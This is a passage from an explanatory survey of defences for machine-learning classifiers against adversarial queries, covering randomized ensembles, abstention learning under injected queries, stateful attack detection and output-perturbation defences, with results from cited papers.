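The 55% is too high to be the accuracy under the strongest attack. An adversary could ignore the second network and use the attack that reduced the adversarially trained one to 42%. Even if the second network then got every image right, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100%, or 53.6%. The attack in the test must therefore have been weaker than one the researchers already had, assuming the first network in the mixture was as vulnerable as the one they tested alone. For another type of attack, they reported an accuracy of 53%, but the same calculation gives a maximum of 48%.

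*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), by Dbouk and Shanbhag, identifies a flaw in the standard attack that helps explain such results. The attack follows the slope of the loss, as in adversarial training, and against a mixture of linear classifiers it can fail to find a harmful change even when one exists. For example, moving one of the circles at 0 to the left increases one classifier's loss and reduces the other's equally, so the average slope is zero and the attack doesn't move the circle. But moving it far enough in either direction would fool one of the classifiers.

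Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for mixtures that provably avoids this failure when the classifiers are linear. According to their follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), they and a separate group independently broke Pinot and colleagues' defence. The follow-up also works out when mixtures can help and proposes a new way to train them. The theorems in favour of mixtures still hold, but they don't guarantee that a particular training method will find a good mixture.

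Retries are a problem here too, because the reported accuracy is an average over the random choice of network for each image. If a change fools only the network that the learner uses 20% of the time, an adversary who can resubmit the same altered image will need five attempts on average to succeed.

### Choosing among classifiers by self-play

A learner may also want several classifiers because protecting against strong attacks takes a lot of resources. *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) describes a learner that has trained classifiers to withstand attacks of different strengths. It doesn't know whether a query is clean or how strongly an adversary has altered it, so it chooses a classifier based on how common it believes each kind of query is.

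The method treats each strength of attack as a type of adversary, with clean queries as strength zero. For a classifier *L*, the learner calculates

expected utility = the sum over strengths *i* of *p*(*i*) × [ P(*L* is correct for strength *i*) × *v*(*L*, *i*) − *c*(*L*) ]

where *p*(*i*) is the believed share of queries with strength *i*, *v*(*L*, *i*) is the value of a correct prediction, and *c*(*L*) is the cost of using the classifier. To estimate the shares, the learner plays a repeated game against a simulated adversary:

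1. The learner chooses a classifier, or probabilities for several, using its current beliefs.
2. The simulated adversary sees this choice, selects a strength and sends ten queries.
3. Both sides receive their payoffs. The adversary's payoff depends on how often the learner is wrong, minus the cost of generating the altered queries.
4. The two sides continue to take turns until they reach a depth of 20 in the tree of possible moves. The program passes the payoffs back up the tree to show which early moves led to good results.
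5. The learner updates its beliefs and starts another trial, for ten trials in total.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried two ways of choosing moves in this search. In the first, each side picks its best response to what it expects its opponent to do. The second adds a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on a familiar option. For updating beliefs, they compared counting how often each strength followed each classifier with applying Bayes' rule.

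The experiments tested the method on Yelp reviews, which a neural network had to label as positive or negative. An attack of strength 1 replaced one influential character in a review, and stronger attacks replaced more. The learner had an unhardened network and two hardened copies of it. Each copy was trained further on 200,000 altered reviews, one on attacks of strength 1 and the other on attacks of strength 2.

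Their accuracy figures show how the choice depends on the mix of queries. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1, and using the strength-2 network instead of the unhardened one subtracts 0.01 per query. If 90% of queries are clean and the rest have strength 2, the unhardened network is right 92.2% of the time and the strength-2 network 92.8%. That gain of 0.006 per query is less than the 0.01 subtracted, so the unhardened network is the better choice. If half the queries have strength 2, the figures are 85.5% and 87.8%, a gain of 0.023, and the strength-2 network is better.

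The table compares the accuracy of each network used alone with that of self-play, using the search that gives a bonus to rarely tried moves. In each test, 98% of the queries were of the kind listed.

| Queries | Unhardened network | Strength-1 network | Strength-2 network | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Strength 1 | 86.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Strength 2 | 77.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
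| Strength 3 | 68.1% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

Self-play was less accurate than always using the strength-2 network, by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable and report a higher overall utility, because the learner often used a network that carried a smaller penalty in the utility. The learner only partly matched its networks to the strength of the attacks, although they say that it did match them. It used the strength-2 network for 51% of the strength-2 test, more than any other network, but it used the strength-1 network for only 24% of the strength-1 test, less than any other.

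The gain in utility depends on the assumption that a hardened network uses more resources per query. All three networks have the same architecture, so they should need about the same computation per query, and the learner has already trained them all. If they use the same resources, the learner would do better to use the strength-2 network for every query, since it is also about as accurate on clean reviews as the others. The method makes more sense when the stronger option uses more resources per query, as a much larger model or a human reviewer would.

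In a separate test with random mixes of queries, the learner's estimate came within about 5% of the true mix after around six trials, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. Counting was faster than Bayes' rule but less accurate. However, the simulated adversary drew its attacks from the true mix, which a deployed learner doesn't know. The learner would first need evidence from real queries to build a realistic simulation.

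A real adversary could also try to influence that evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues note that it might use weak or infrequent attacks to mislead the learner. For example, it could send mostly clean queries until the learner switched to the unhardened network, then send the attack it had been saving.

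## Refusing to answer suspicious queries

A provider that can't tell whether a message is spam can hold it for a person to check or put it in a quarantine folder. In this approach, called abstention, the learner makes no prediction, and a person or a cautious default handles the query instead.

Abstention matters most when the adversary can send any query at all. Many of the defences covered so far assume that the adversary makes only limited changes to a real message, but real adversaries sometimes make large ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of explicit images that people had disguised to get past detectors. Some disguises were as crude as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture.

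### A gap that the adversary can always split

Suppose a filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and a message is spam if its score reaches an unknown cut-off. If the highest-scoring legitimate message so far scored 0.4 and the lowest-scoring spam scored 0.6, the cut-off lies in the gap between them. The learner can correctly classify any message that scores outside this gap.

An adversary can query the midpoint, 0.5, where either answer could be wrong. Each mistake halves the gap, but the adversary can then query the midpoint of the new gap. If the learner is deterministic and must answer every query, the adversary can predict its answers, plan all the queries in advance and pick a cut-off that makes every answer wrong. A learner that guesses at random would still be wrong about half the time.

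A learner that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake, and it rarely refuses ordinary queries. The first *t* ordinary queries come independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the one that arrived last. The last one can fall in the gap left by the others only if it has the highest score of the *t* below the cut-off or the lowest at or above it. At most two of the queries meet this condition, so the learner refuses the *t*-th ordinary query with probability at most 2/*t*. Injected queries can't raise this probability, because their correct labels can only narrow the gap.

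A probability can't exceed 1, so over 1,000 ordinary queries the expected number of refusals is at most

1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/4 + … + 2/1000 ≈ 14

This holds however many queries the adversary injects. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, with the total as 2 log *T* for *T* queries. It gives the probability for each query as 1/*n*, which doesn't account for the cut-off having a nearest neighbour on each side.

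Refusing whenever the answer is uncertain doesn't work for most other kinds of rule. Suppose spam falls within a range of scores instead of above a cut-off. Until the learner has seen some spam, a narrow spam range could lie between any two legitimate messages, so the learner would have to refuse nearly every new query. A better learner checks the nearest known message on each side, predicts their label if they share one, and abstains otherwise. With *k* separate spam ranges, this learner makes at most *k* mistakes, because each mistake reveals a range, or a space between ranges, that it had missed. The number of ordinary queries it refuses still grows only with log *T*.

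### Choosing refusals after seeing the whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues study a learner that sees a whole batch of queries before it decides which to refuse. It first trains a classifier *h* on *n* labelled examples from the ordinary distribution. An adversary who knows *h*, the training data and the learner's algorithm then chooses *n* queries of any kind. The learner sees these queries without their labels, refuses some of them and answers the rest with *h*.

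The learner should give few wrong answers on the batch and refuse few ordinary queries. It can't guarantee few refusals on the batch itself, since the adversary may have made every query in it unlike anything in the training data.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class for another classifier that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on many queries in the batch. "Many" means more than a share *ε* of the batch, leaving out queries already refused.
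3. If there is one, refuse every query on which the two classifiers disagree, and search again.
4. When no such classifier is left, answer the remaining queries with *h*.

The argument assumes that the class contains the correct rule, so *h* can fit the training data perfectly. The correct rule then agrees with *h* on every training example. If the queries that *h* still answers incorrectly made up more than a share *ε* of the batch, the search would find the correct rule or another suitable classifier, and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, these errors make up at most a share *ε* of the batch.

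The algorithm rarely refuses ordinary queries because it never refuses a training example. Each round refuses more than a fraction *ε* of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/*ε* rounds. If all *n* ordinary training examples fall outside so few refused regions, a new ordinary query is unlikely to fall inside one.

A smaller *ε* means fewer wrong answers but more refusals. Let *d* be the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of queries that the class can label in every possible way. With the best balance, and with probability at least 1 − *δ*, both rates are at most

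√[(2*d*/*n*) × log₂(2*n*)] + (1/*n*) × log₂(1/*δ*)

For *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, this is about 6%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both rates are proportional to √(*d*/*n*), while the error rate in ordinary learning is proportional to *d*/*n*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than √(*d*/*n*), and that more training data can't make up for a shortage of test queries.

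The learner needs to see the batch to notice when an adversary sends the same misjudged message repeatedly. A single copy may look ordinary, but Rejectron refuses 100,000 copies in a region without training examples because they stand out.

Rejectron's guarantee is useful against mass mailings but gives little protection against a single fraudulent email to a company's accountant. That email contributes only one error in 100,000, far below the level at which Rejectron reacts, and a 6% error rate allows 6,000 wrong answers.

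A mail provider also can't hold every message until a large batch has arrived. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service that must answer immediately could run the check afterwards, for example once a day, and flag the refused items for inspection. They tested a related algorithm on handwritten letters. In one test they repeated the classifier's mistakes many times, and in another they trained on lower-case letters only and then mixed capitals into the queries. The algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it answered, and most of those it refused were repeated mistakes or capitals. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

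Refusals may also mainly affect people who are poorly represented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of face classifiers that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. Refusing to classify dark-skinned faces could also be harmful, so they recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

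A coarser approach lets the learner reject a whole batch of test queries. In the model introduced by *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner either rejects the batch or returns a classifier that is accurate on it, and it must accept if the queries have the same distribution as the training data. A learner that refuses individual queries can also do this, by accepting the batch whenever it would refuse only a few queries.

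The reverse conversion is harder, but *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved it possible. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between training and test queries. The method turns that difference into a weak test for single queries, then keeps splitting the space of queries into regions until, in each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the queries come from one source.

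Rejecting whole batches is computationally no easier than refusing single queries, unless the learner can assume something about the training distribution. Without such an assumption, an efficient way to do either for linear classifiers would solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner choose inputs and get their correct labels before it sees the test set.

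A mail provider that rejected whole batches would also let an adversary get a day's legitimate mail rejected by adding enough strange messages to the batch.

### Refusing one query at a time

Most deployed models have to respond to each query as it arrives. Goel and colleagues model this as a sequence of *T* rounds. Before the first round, the adversary picks the distribution of ordinary queries and the correct rule, which must belong to a class the learner knows. Each round then goes as follows:

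1. The adversary decides whether to inject a query, without seeing the ordinary query that would otherwise arrive.
2. The learner receives either the adversary's query or a fresh ordinary one, and isn't told which.
3. The learner predicts one of two labels or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions on all queries plus the number of refusals on ordinary queries. Refusing an injected query doesn't count as an error because the adversary may inject as many as it likes. If it did, an adversary could keep querying the midpoint of the gap, and each time the learner would have to either guess or add an error by refusing. Its error would then grow in proportion to the number of injected queries, whatever it did.

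Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can't calculate its own error, because it is never told which queries the adversary injected. So a provider couldn't tell from its logs whether its filter was refusing too much ordinary mail.

In this model, an injected query may cause a wrong answer when it arrives. Every query later becomes a training example, so the injected query may also distort what the learner infers afterwards, even though its label is correct. Goel and colleagues therefore describe their setting as a blend of attacks at prediction time and attacks on training data.

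### When the learner knows the ordinary distribution

In the cut-off example with *T* = 1,000, a learner given the distribution of ordinary queries can calculate the probability that one falls in the gap. As long as this probability is above 1/1,000, the learner answers queries in the gap. It chooses the answer that, if correct, would leave more of the gap's probability undecided. If that answer is wrong, the cut-off lies in the other part, so the gap's probability falls by at least half. After ten mistakes it is below 1/1,000. From then on the learner abstains in the gap, and the expected number of ordinary queries it abstains on is at most one.

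Cut-offs don't need this method, because refusing everywhere in the gap already works well, but the method is useful because it extends to any class with a finite VC dimension *d*. The learner replaces the gap's probability with *ρ*ₖ, the probability that the rules still consistent with the data can label *k* fresh ordinary queries in every possible way. For each new query, it calculates what *ρ*ₖ would become under each of the two possible labels. It abstains if both values are at least 60% of the current one. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value, so a mistake cuts *ρ*ₖ by at least 40%.

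The learner starts with *k* = *d* and moves to *k* − 1 once *ρ*ₖ falls to *T*^(−*k*). Each stage allows a number of mistakes proportional to *k* log *T*, so the total is of order *d*² log *T*. In expectation, the learner refuses at most 6*d* ordinary queries over all *T* rounds.

Refusals are rare because an ordinary query seldom leaves *ρ*ₖ high under both labels. If it did, many sets of *k* queries could still take every labelling, whichever label the new query had. Adding the new query to any of these sets would give a set of *k* + 1 queries that can take every labelling, and the previous stage has already made sets of that size with this property very unlikely.

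Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with *d* instead of *d*². Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this with a learner that tracks all the *ρ*ₖ at once, in the weighted sum

*ρ*₀ + *Tρ*₁ + *T*²*ρ*₂ + … + *T*^*d* *ρ*_*d*

where *ρ*₀ is 1. Every mistake cuts this sum by at least a quarter, and the sum never falls below 1. The learner therefore makes at most *d* × log(1 + *T*) / log(4/3) mistakes and expects to refuse at most two ordinary queries. With *d* = 10 and a million queries, that is about 480 mistakes, compared with roughly 1,400 under the earlier bound.

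### When it has to learn the distribution too

Few learners know the distribution of ordinary queries exactly, and past queries are unreliable evidence of it if an adversary may have injected some of them. Blanchard and colleagues show that duplicates can easily spoil an estimate. Suppose a learner estimates the gap's probability by removing each past query in turn and checking whether the others still determine its label. In a history of 100 different queries, only the two closest to the cut-off fail this check, so the estimate is 2%. An adversary then resends one of the other queries 900 times. The copies all pass the check, so the estimate falls to 0.2%, although the gap is as wide as before.

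Goel and colleagues found methods that avoid such estimates for classes with VC dimension 1 and for rectangles, where each feature has to lie within its own range. The error of these methods grows roughly with √*T* instead of log *T*. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that error of this order is unavoidable for some classes, even with VC dimension 1.

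Their proof uses a tree and a hidden path from its root to one of its leaves. Nodes on the path are spam and all other nodes are legitimate. For 10,000 queries, each node has 100 children, and the adversary divides the queries into 100 blocks of 100. The first block consists of random children of the root, the second consists of random children of the next node on the path, and so on. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary queries, and the adversary injects the queries in all the other blocks.

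The learner can't tell which block is the ordinary one, so each refusal has a 1 in 100 chance of counting as an error. Answering is about as risky, because until the spam node in a block has appeared, each new node has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being it. A mistake in one block doesn't help the learner in the next, so the total error is of order √*T*. A learner that knew the ordinary distribution would recognise the ordinary block, refuse everything else without penalty, and call every node in that block legitimate until it made its one mistake.

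Edelman and Goel also found the first method for half-planes, the class that contains the two-feature spam filter. For every pair of past queries, the learner tracks whether all the filters still consistent with the data give the same query the higher score. It predicts a label only if a mistake would settle many of these comparisons, and otherwise abstains. With the best threshold for "many", mistakes and refusals both grow roughly as *T*^(2/3).

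Earlier work showed that without abstention, an adversary who adds only correctly labelled examples can prevent a learner from reliably learning half-planes. That adversary can use any number of examples to cause one mistake on a chosen query. In the injection model, such an attack adds little to the learner's total error, provided the learner refuses the injected queries or answers them correctly. The one mistake may still harm the person who receives the misjudged message.

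Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, builds a candidate learner for each of many small sets of past rounds, assuming that the set contains only ordinary queries. This assumption holds for at least one candidate. The algorithm then combines the candidates' predictions by majority votes and abstains when too few of them predict. There are far too many candidates to run in practice, so the result is theoretical.

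For any *α* between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost makes on the order of *T*^(3*α*) mistakes and refuses about *d*² × *T*^(1 − *α*) ordinary queries, ignoring logarithms. At *α* = 1/4, both counts grow as *T*^(3/4). Yu and Blanchard also proved that a trade-off is unavoidable for some classes, where any learner must either make on the order of *T*^*α* mistakes or refuse on the order of *T*^(1 − *α*) ordinary queries.

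The AbstainBoost result for all classes requires the adversary to fix its injected queries in advance, so it doesn't cover adaptive adversaries. Proofs for general classes often rely on ordinary queries being able to arrive in any order. But an adaptive adversary can base its injected queries on earlier ordinary ones, so reordering the ordinary queries changes the injected ones too. Yu and Blanchard extended their result to adaptive adversaries for linear classifiers and some other structured classes, but left open whether it holds for every class with a finite VC dimension.

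Blanchard and colleagues have since closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for adversaries who plan in advance. Their learner counts sets of past queries instead of estimating probabilities. It counts a set if the queries in it could still take every labelling when the learner ignores their own labels, and it gives older queries more weight. Duplicate queries can't dilute this count the way they dilute an average. The table shows how the sum of mistakes and wrongful refusals grows under each method, ignoring logarithms and, except in the fourth row, the complexity of the class.

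| Method | Rules it covers | Adversary | Growth of total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1, rectangles | Adaptive | √*T* |
| Edelman and Goel | Half-planes | Adaptive | *T*^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | Any finite VC dimension | Plans in advance | *T*^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any finite VC dimension *d* | Plans in advance | √(*dT*) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Linear classifiers | Adaptive | √*T* |

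The bound in the last row improves on *T*^(2/3) for half-planes only when *T* is enormous, because it includes a factor of (log *T*)⁵. For a million queries, that factor is about 500,000, so the bound is vacuous. The question about adaptive adversaries and general classes is still open.

### Whether the correct label exists and arrives

In these models, one fixed rule from the learner's class gives the correct label for every query. This assumption may be reasonable for illegal images, which US law defines by the image alone, according to Goldwasser and colleagues. It is much less reasonable for spam, because two people can disagree about whether the same newsletter is spam.

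The assumption also fails if the learner's features omit information needed to classify messages correctly. In the earlier example, a sender changes a spam message's features from (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28), and it is still spam. If a legitimate message has the same two feature values, no rule based on those features can classify both correctly. Abstention protects a learner that hasn't yet found the right rule, but if the features are inadequate, there may be no such rule.

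Even one wrong label can cause many errors. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5, scores are spread evenly, and the first label wrongly marks a message at 0.1 as spam. The learner then blocks everything above 0.1 without abstaining, including the 40% of messages that score between 0.1 and 0.5 and are legitimate. Once one of those messages gets its correct label, no cut-off fits all the data and the method can't give an answer.

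Heinzler adapted the cut-off learner to labels that are wrong at random and proved bounds on its mistakes and refusals. The main difficulty is deciding when to rule anything out, because any single label may be wrong. In the batch setting, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if even the best rule in the class errs on a share *η* of queries, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √*η*, which is on the order of 10% when *η* is 1%. Neither result covers an adversary who deliberately mislabels messages, for example by marking their own spam as legitimate.

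The learner also needs to receive correct labels. If a filter deletes a legitimate message, the recipient may never find out, in which case the provider won't learn of its mistake. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with branch prediction, where labels come automatically. A processor can predict which way a program will branch and start work early, or wait until the branch is determined. Either way, it soon has the correct answer, and waiting makes the program no slower than it would be on a processor that never predicts.

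### Flooding the reviewers

Refusing an adversary's query may well take a processor almost no work, but it takes up reviewers' time if a person has to look at every refused query. Suppose 14 of the 1,000 ordinary messages a provider receives in a day score in the gap, and its reviewers can check 100 messages a day. An adversary sends 10,000 more messages that also score in the gap. The learner correctly refuses all of the adversary's messages, and its error under the model doesn't change. But the reviewers now have 10,014 messages to check and can get through only about 1% of them. If they pick messages at random, there is an 87% chance that they check none of the 14 ordinary ones.

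The flood also stops the learner from getting labels. A learner that abstains everywhere in the gap narrows it only because someone supplies the correct label after each refusal. Without those labels, the gap stays the same and the learner keeps refusing the same share of ordinary mail. A learner that starts with no labelled examples would refuse every message forever.

Some methods don't need labels for the queries they refuse. Goel and colleagues' algorithm for a known distribution gives the same guarantee without them. Blanchard and colleagues achieve nearly the same rates without them when the distribution is unknown. Their learner gets its labels by answering some uncertain queries and being told when it is wrong, so it is not guaranteed to avoid all mistakes.

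A provider could also rely on a default instead of reviewers. Yu and Blanchard mention a conservative default policy as an option for content moderation. If the filter quarantines every refused message, the adversary gains nothing from the flood, and only the 14 ordinary senders suffer. If the filter delivers refused messages to avoid losing legitimate mail, the adversary only has to get its messages refused.

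Other work counts every refusal as a loss, whoever sent the query. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) do this for language models that may reply "I don't know" in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. They limit the share of the model's answers that are wrong and try to keep refusals low, but a model that refused every question would also meet the limit.

If each review adds to the provider's loss, the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of injected queries, which refusals without a penalty were meant to prevent. Abstention then works only if something else, such as a cap on each account or a charge for each message, limits how many queries an adversary can send.

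## Watching the query stream and altering the answers

A spammer probes a filter by sending the same advertisement many times with small changes. Any one copy may look harmless, but a provider that compares each message with earlier ones can spot the series. It can then close the account, reject further copies or return misleading answers, all without retraining the filter.

### Detecting an attack from its query history

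*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a separate query history for each user of an image classifier. For every new query, it finds the *k* most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the learner closes the account.

Chen and colleagues trained a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. They compared these lists rather than the pixels, because shifting a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values. The lists also take up less space than the images and reveal less about what users have sent. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order. They noted that a real service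 might need a lower rate.

Chen and colleagues aimed to make attacks expensive. An adversary who loses an account has to open another, which may require a fee or a new phone number, so they count how many accounts an attack uses up. The detector clears the history after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm for every *k* + 1 queries, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out. If *k* is 50, an attack of 20,000 queries uses up at most 392 accounts.

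An adversary could also avoid setting off any alarm by using 400 accounts and abandoning each after 50 queries. Against an adversary who knows the method, watching each account separately is therefore little better than capping the number of similar queries per account.

### Attacks spread over many accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely. With a step of 50, for example, 127 and 130 both become 2. It then converts overlapping stretches of pixels into short codes with a hash function, which gives identical stretches the same code and different stretches unrelated ones. A small set of these codes serves as the image's fingerprint. Near-identical images share many codes, and the average lookup time doesn't depend on the number of images in the database.

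Li and colleagues tested five attacks that normally take thousands of queries. Blacklight detected four within two to six queries, and the fifth after fewer than 40 on average. It also flagged over 90% of the queries in the first four attacks, while the account-based method flagged under 2%. The flagging rate matters when an adversary switches accounts and continues the attack. Such attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the account-based method and never against Blacklight, which rejected every query it flagged.

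A learner can't store fingerprints forever, and Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two. An adversary who sends one query between daily resets will never produce a match, but a 1,000-query attack then takes almost three years.

Detection from query history can't stop an adversary who builds an attack on a different model and sends only the finished query, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining their detector with adversarial training.

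### Disguised queries and honest look-alikes

Adversaries can also make their queries less alike. They might add random changes, or rotate a picture slightly so that the model still gives the same answer but the detector finds no match. Chen and colleagues reported that their detector withstood the disguises they tried. Later attacks were more successful. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), by Feng, Hooda and colleagues, introduced OARS, which uses the detector's rejections to learn how different successive queries need to be to avoid detection.

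The learner can respond by treating looser matches as suspicious, but this flags more honest users. For example, a fixed camera sends almost the same picture all day, and a newsletter goes out in thousands of nearly identical copies. The 2022 version of *Blacklight* extends the method to text, where a mail provider would immediately face this problem. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, designers usually balance missed attacks against false alarms by trial and error, with little theory about how good the trade-off can get.

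Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second check, based on how the model's scores change over time. An adversary picks each query in the light of earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attack progresses. The scores of camera frames should vary without a trend. The method works as follows:

1. Group similar queries, using loose matching and secret random rounding that makes the matching harder to reverse-engineer.
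2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, list the model's scores for the class it predicted on the first one.
3. Apply the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. Flag the group if the test's *p*-value is below 0.025.

The learner can do this even if users see only decisions, because it still has the scores. Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of query sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

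| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | Noisy copies of one photograph | Camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity and timing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences and the new method again flagged none. After tuning, Blacklight raised no false alarms but missed about half the attacks.

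In a harder test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among thousands of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, they report an average detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 91% and 42% for Blacklight at its recommended settings. The paper defines the false-positive rate in two ways. If 6% is the share of honest queries flagged, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would have 60,000 false alarms. Honest queries might also produce a trend in the scores when a scene changes gradually, for example as daylight fades.

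Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, while the two decision-based attacks they timed needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries against an undefended model. They also ran OARS against the similarity check alone. On ImageNet, OARS succeeded against Blacklight for 35% or 55% of images, depending on the underlying attack, but never against the similarity check within 50,000 queries. They used only 20 images per dataset, so a true success rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. The test also didn't include an adversary who tries to hide the trend in the scores, which the method uses to prevent false alarms.

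### Adding noise

A learner can also make each answer less informative. Returning only decisions is the simplest way, though decision-based attacks still work with enough queries.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add random noise to every query before the model processes it. In the two-feature spam filter, the message at (3, 1) scores 8, and raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score to 8.03. If noise typically shifts each score by 0.1, it hides this difference from the sender, but it hardly matters if the sender raises *a* by 1 and the score rises by 3. Qin and colleagues found that the protection depends on the ratio of the learner's noise to the adversary's changes. Large changes are less useful against a neural network, because its scores don't change linearly, but the adversary can also repeat a query and average the answers,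 which cuts the noise to a tenth after a hundred repetitions.

Noise also causes errors on honest queries. In tests by Fu and colleagues, it made one network misclassify 2.6% or 4.2% of the images it had classified correctly without noise, depending on the amount added.

### Scores that mislead the search

Score-based attacks on images try to lower the margin between the top two scores. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, keep the predicted class but change the margin that users see. Their defence, AAA, divides the range of margins into intervals and, in its simplest version, reverses the order within each. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An adversary who lowers the true margin within an interval therefore sees it rise and rejects the change. Chen et al. reported 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square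 Attack, which alters square patches of an image, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training.

The adversary can respond by accepting changes that raise the displayed margin. Fu and colleagues tested an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. It cut the accuracy of a network with this version of AAA to 22.2%, from 73.4% under the ordinary attack. With a later version of AAA, in which the displayed margin both rises and falls within each interval, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 36.8%.

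Their own method, Dashed Line Defense, is meant to mislead the search in both directions. With intervals of length 6 and their other settings, a true margin *L* between 0 and 6 appears as one of two values:

1.8 + 0.7*L* or 1.8 − 0.3*L*

The choice depends on which of many narrow bands *L* falls in, and the bands alternate between the two formulas. Here are four examples.

| True margin | Displayed margin |
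|---|---|
| 4.1 | 4.67 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 |

An adversary who lowers the margin from 4.1 to 4.0 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. Every smaller positive margin then looks worse, so the search stops unless a single step takes the margin below zero and changes the prediction. An adversary who looks for rises instead would accept the move from 4.0 to 3.9, but the next rise may lead back to 4.1.

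Fu and colleagues analyzed a version that picks between the formulas by coin toss. They proved that if the true margin starts at 6 or more and no step changes it by more than 0.5, the ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2,048, however many queries it uses. The theorem doesn't cover adversaries who sometimes accept apparent setbacks.

Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The table shows the percentage that one network still classified correctly.

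| Attack | No defence | Noise (larger amount) | AAA, simplest version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Sometimes accepts setbacks | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Accepts setbacks less often over time | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. Fu and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but it holds only among the attacks and defences they tried. The attack that produced this result is also weak, since it leaves an undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. An attack that tolerates misleading scores without losing so much strength could do more damage. The researchers acknowledge that the defence has no effect on decision-based attacks, because it doesn't change the predicted class.

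### Gradient confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues adjusts the output probabilities to mislead an adversary about which changes to an image lower the margin fastest. For each query, it takes these steps:

1. Calculate how the model's scores respond to small changes in the image, and from this the true direction in which the margin changes fastest.
2. Search for output probabilities whose own margin would appear to change in a direction as opposed to the true one as possible. The total change to the probabilities should stay within 0.5.
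3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and if necessary swap two of them so that the predicted class stays the same.

Unlike Dashed Line Defense, this method requires access to the model's internals. It also makes predictions take about 15% longer. It always gives the same answer to the same query, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

The table gives the attacks' success rates on a CIFAR-10 network. Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image and limited either the straight-line distance between the original and altered images or the largest change in any one colour value.

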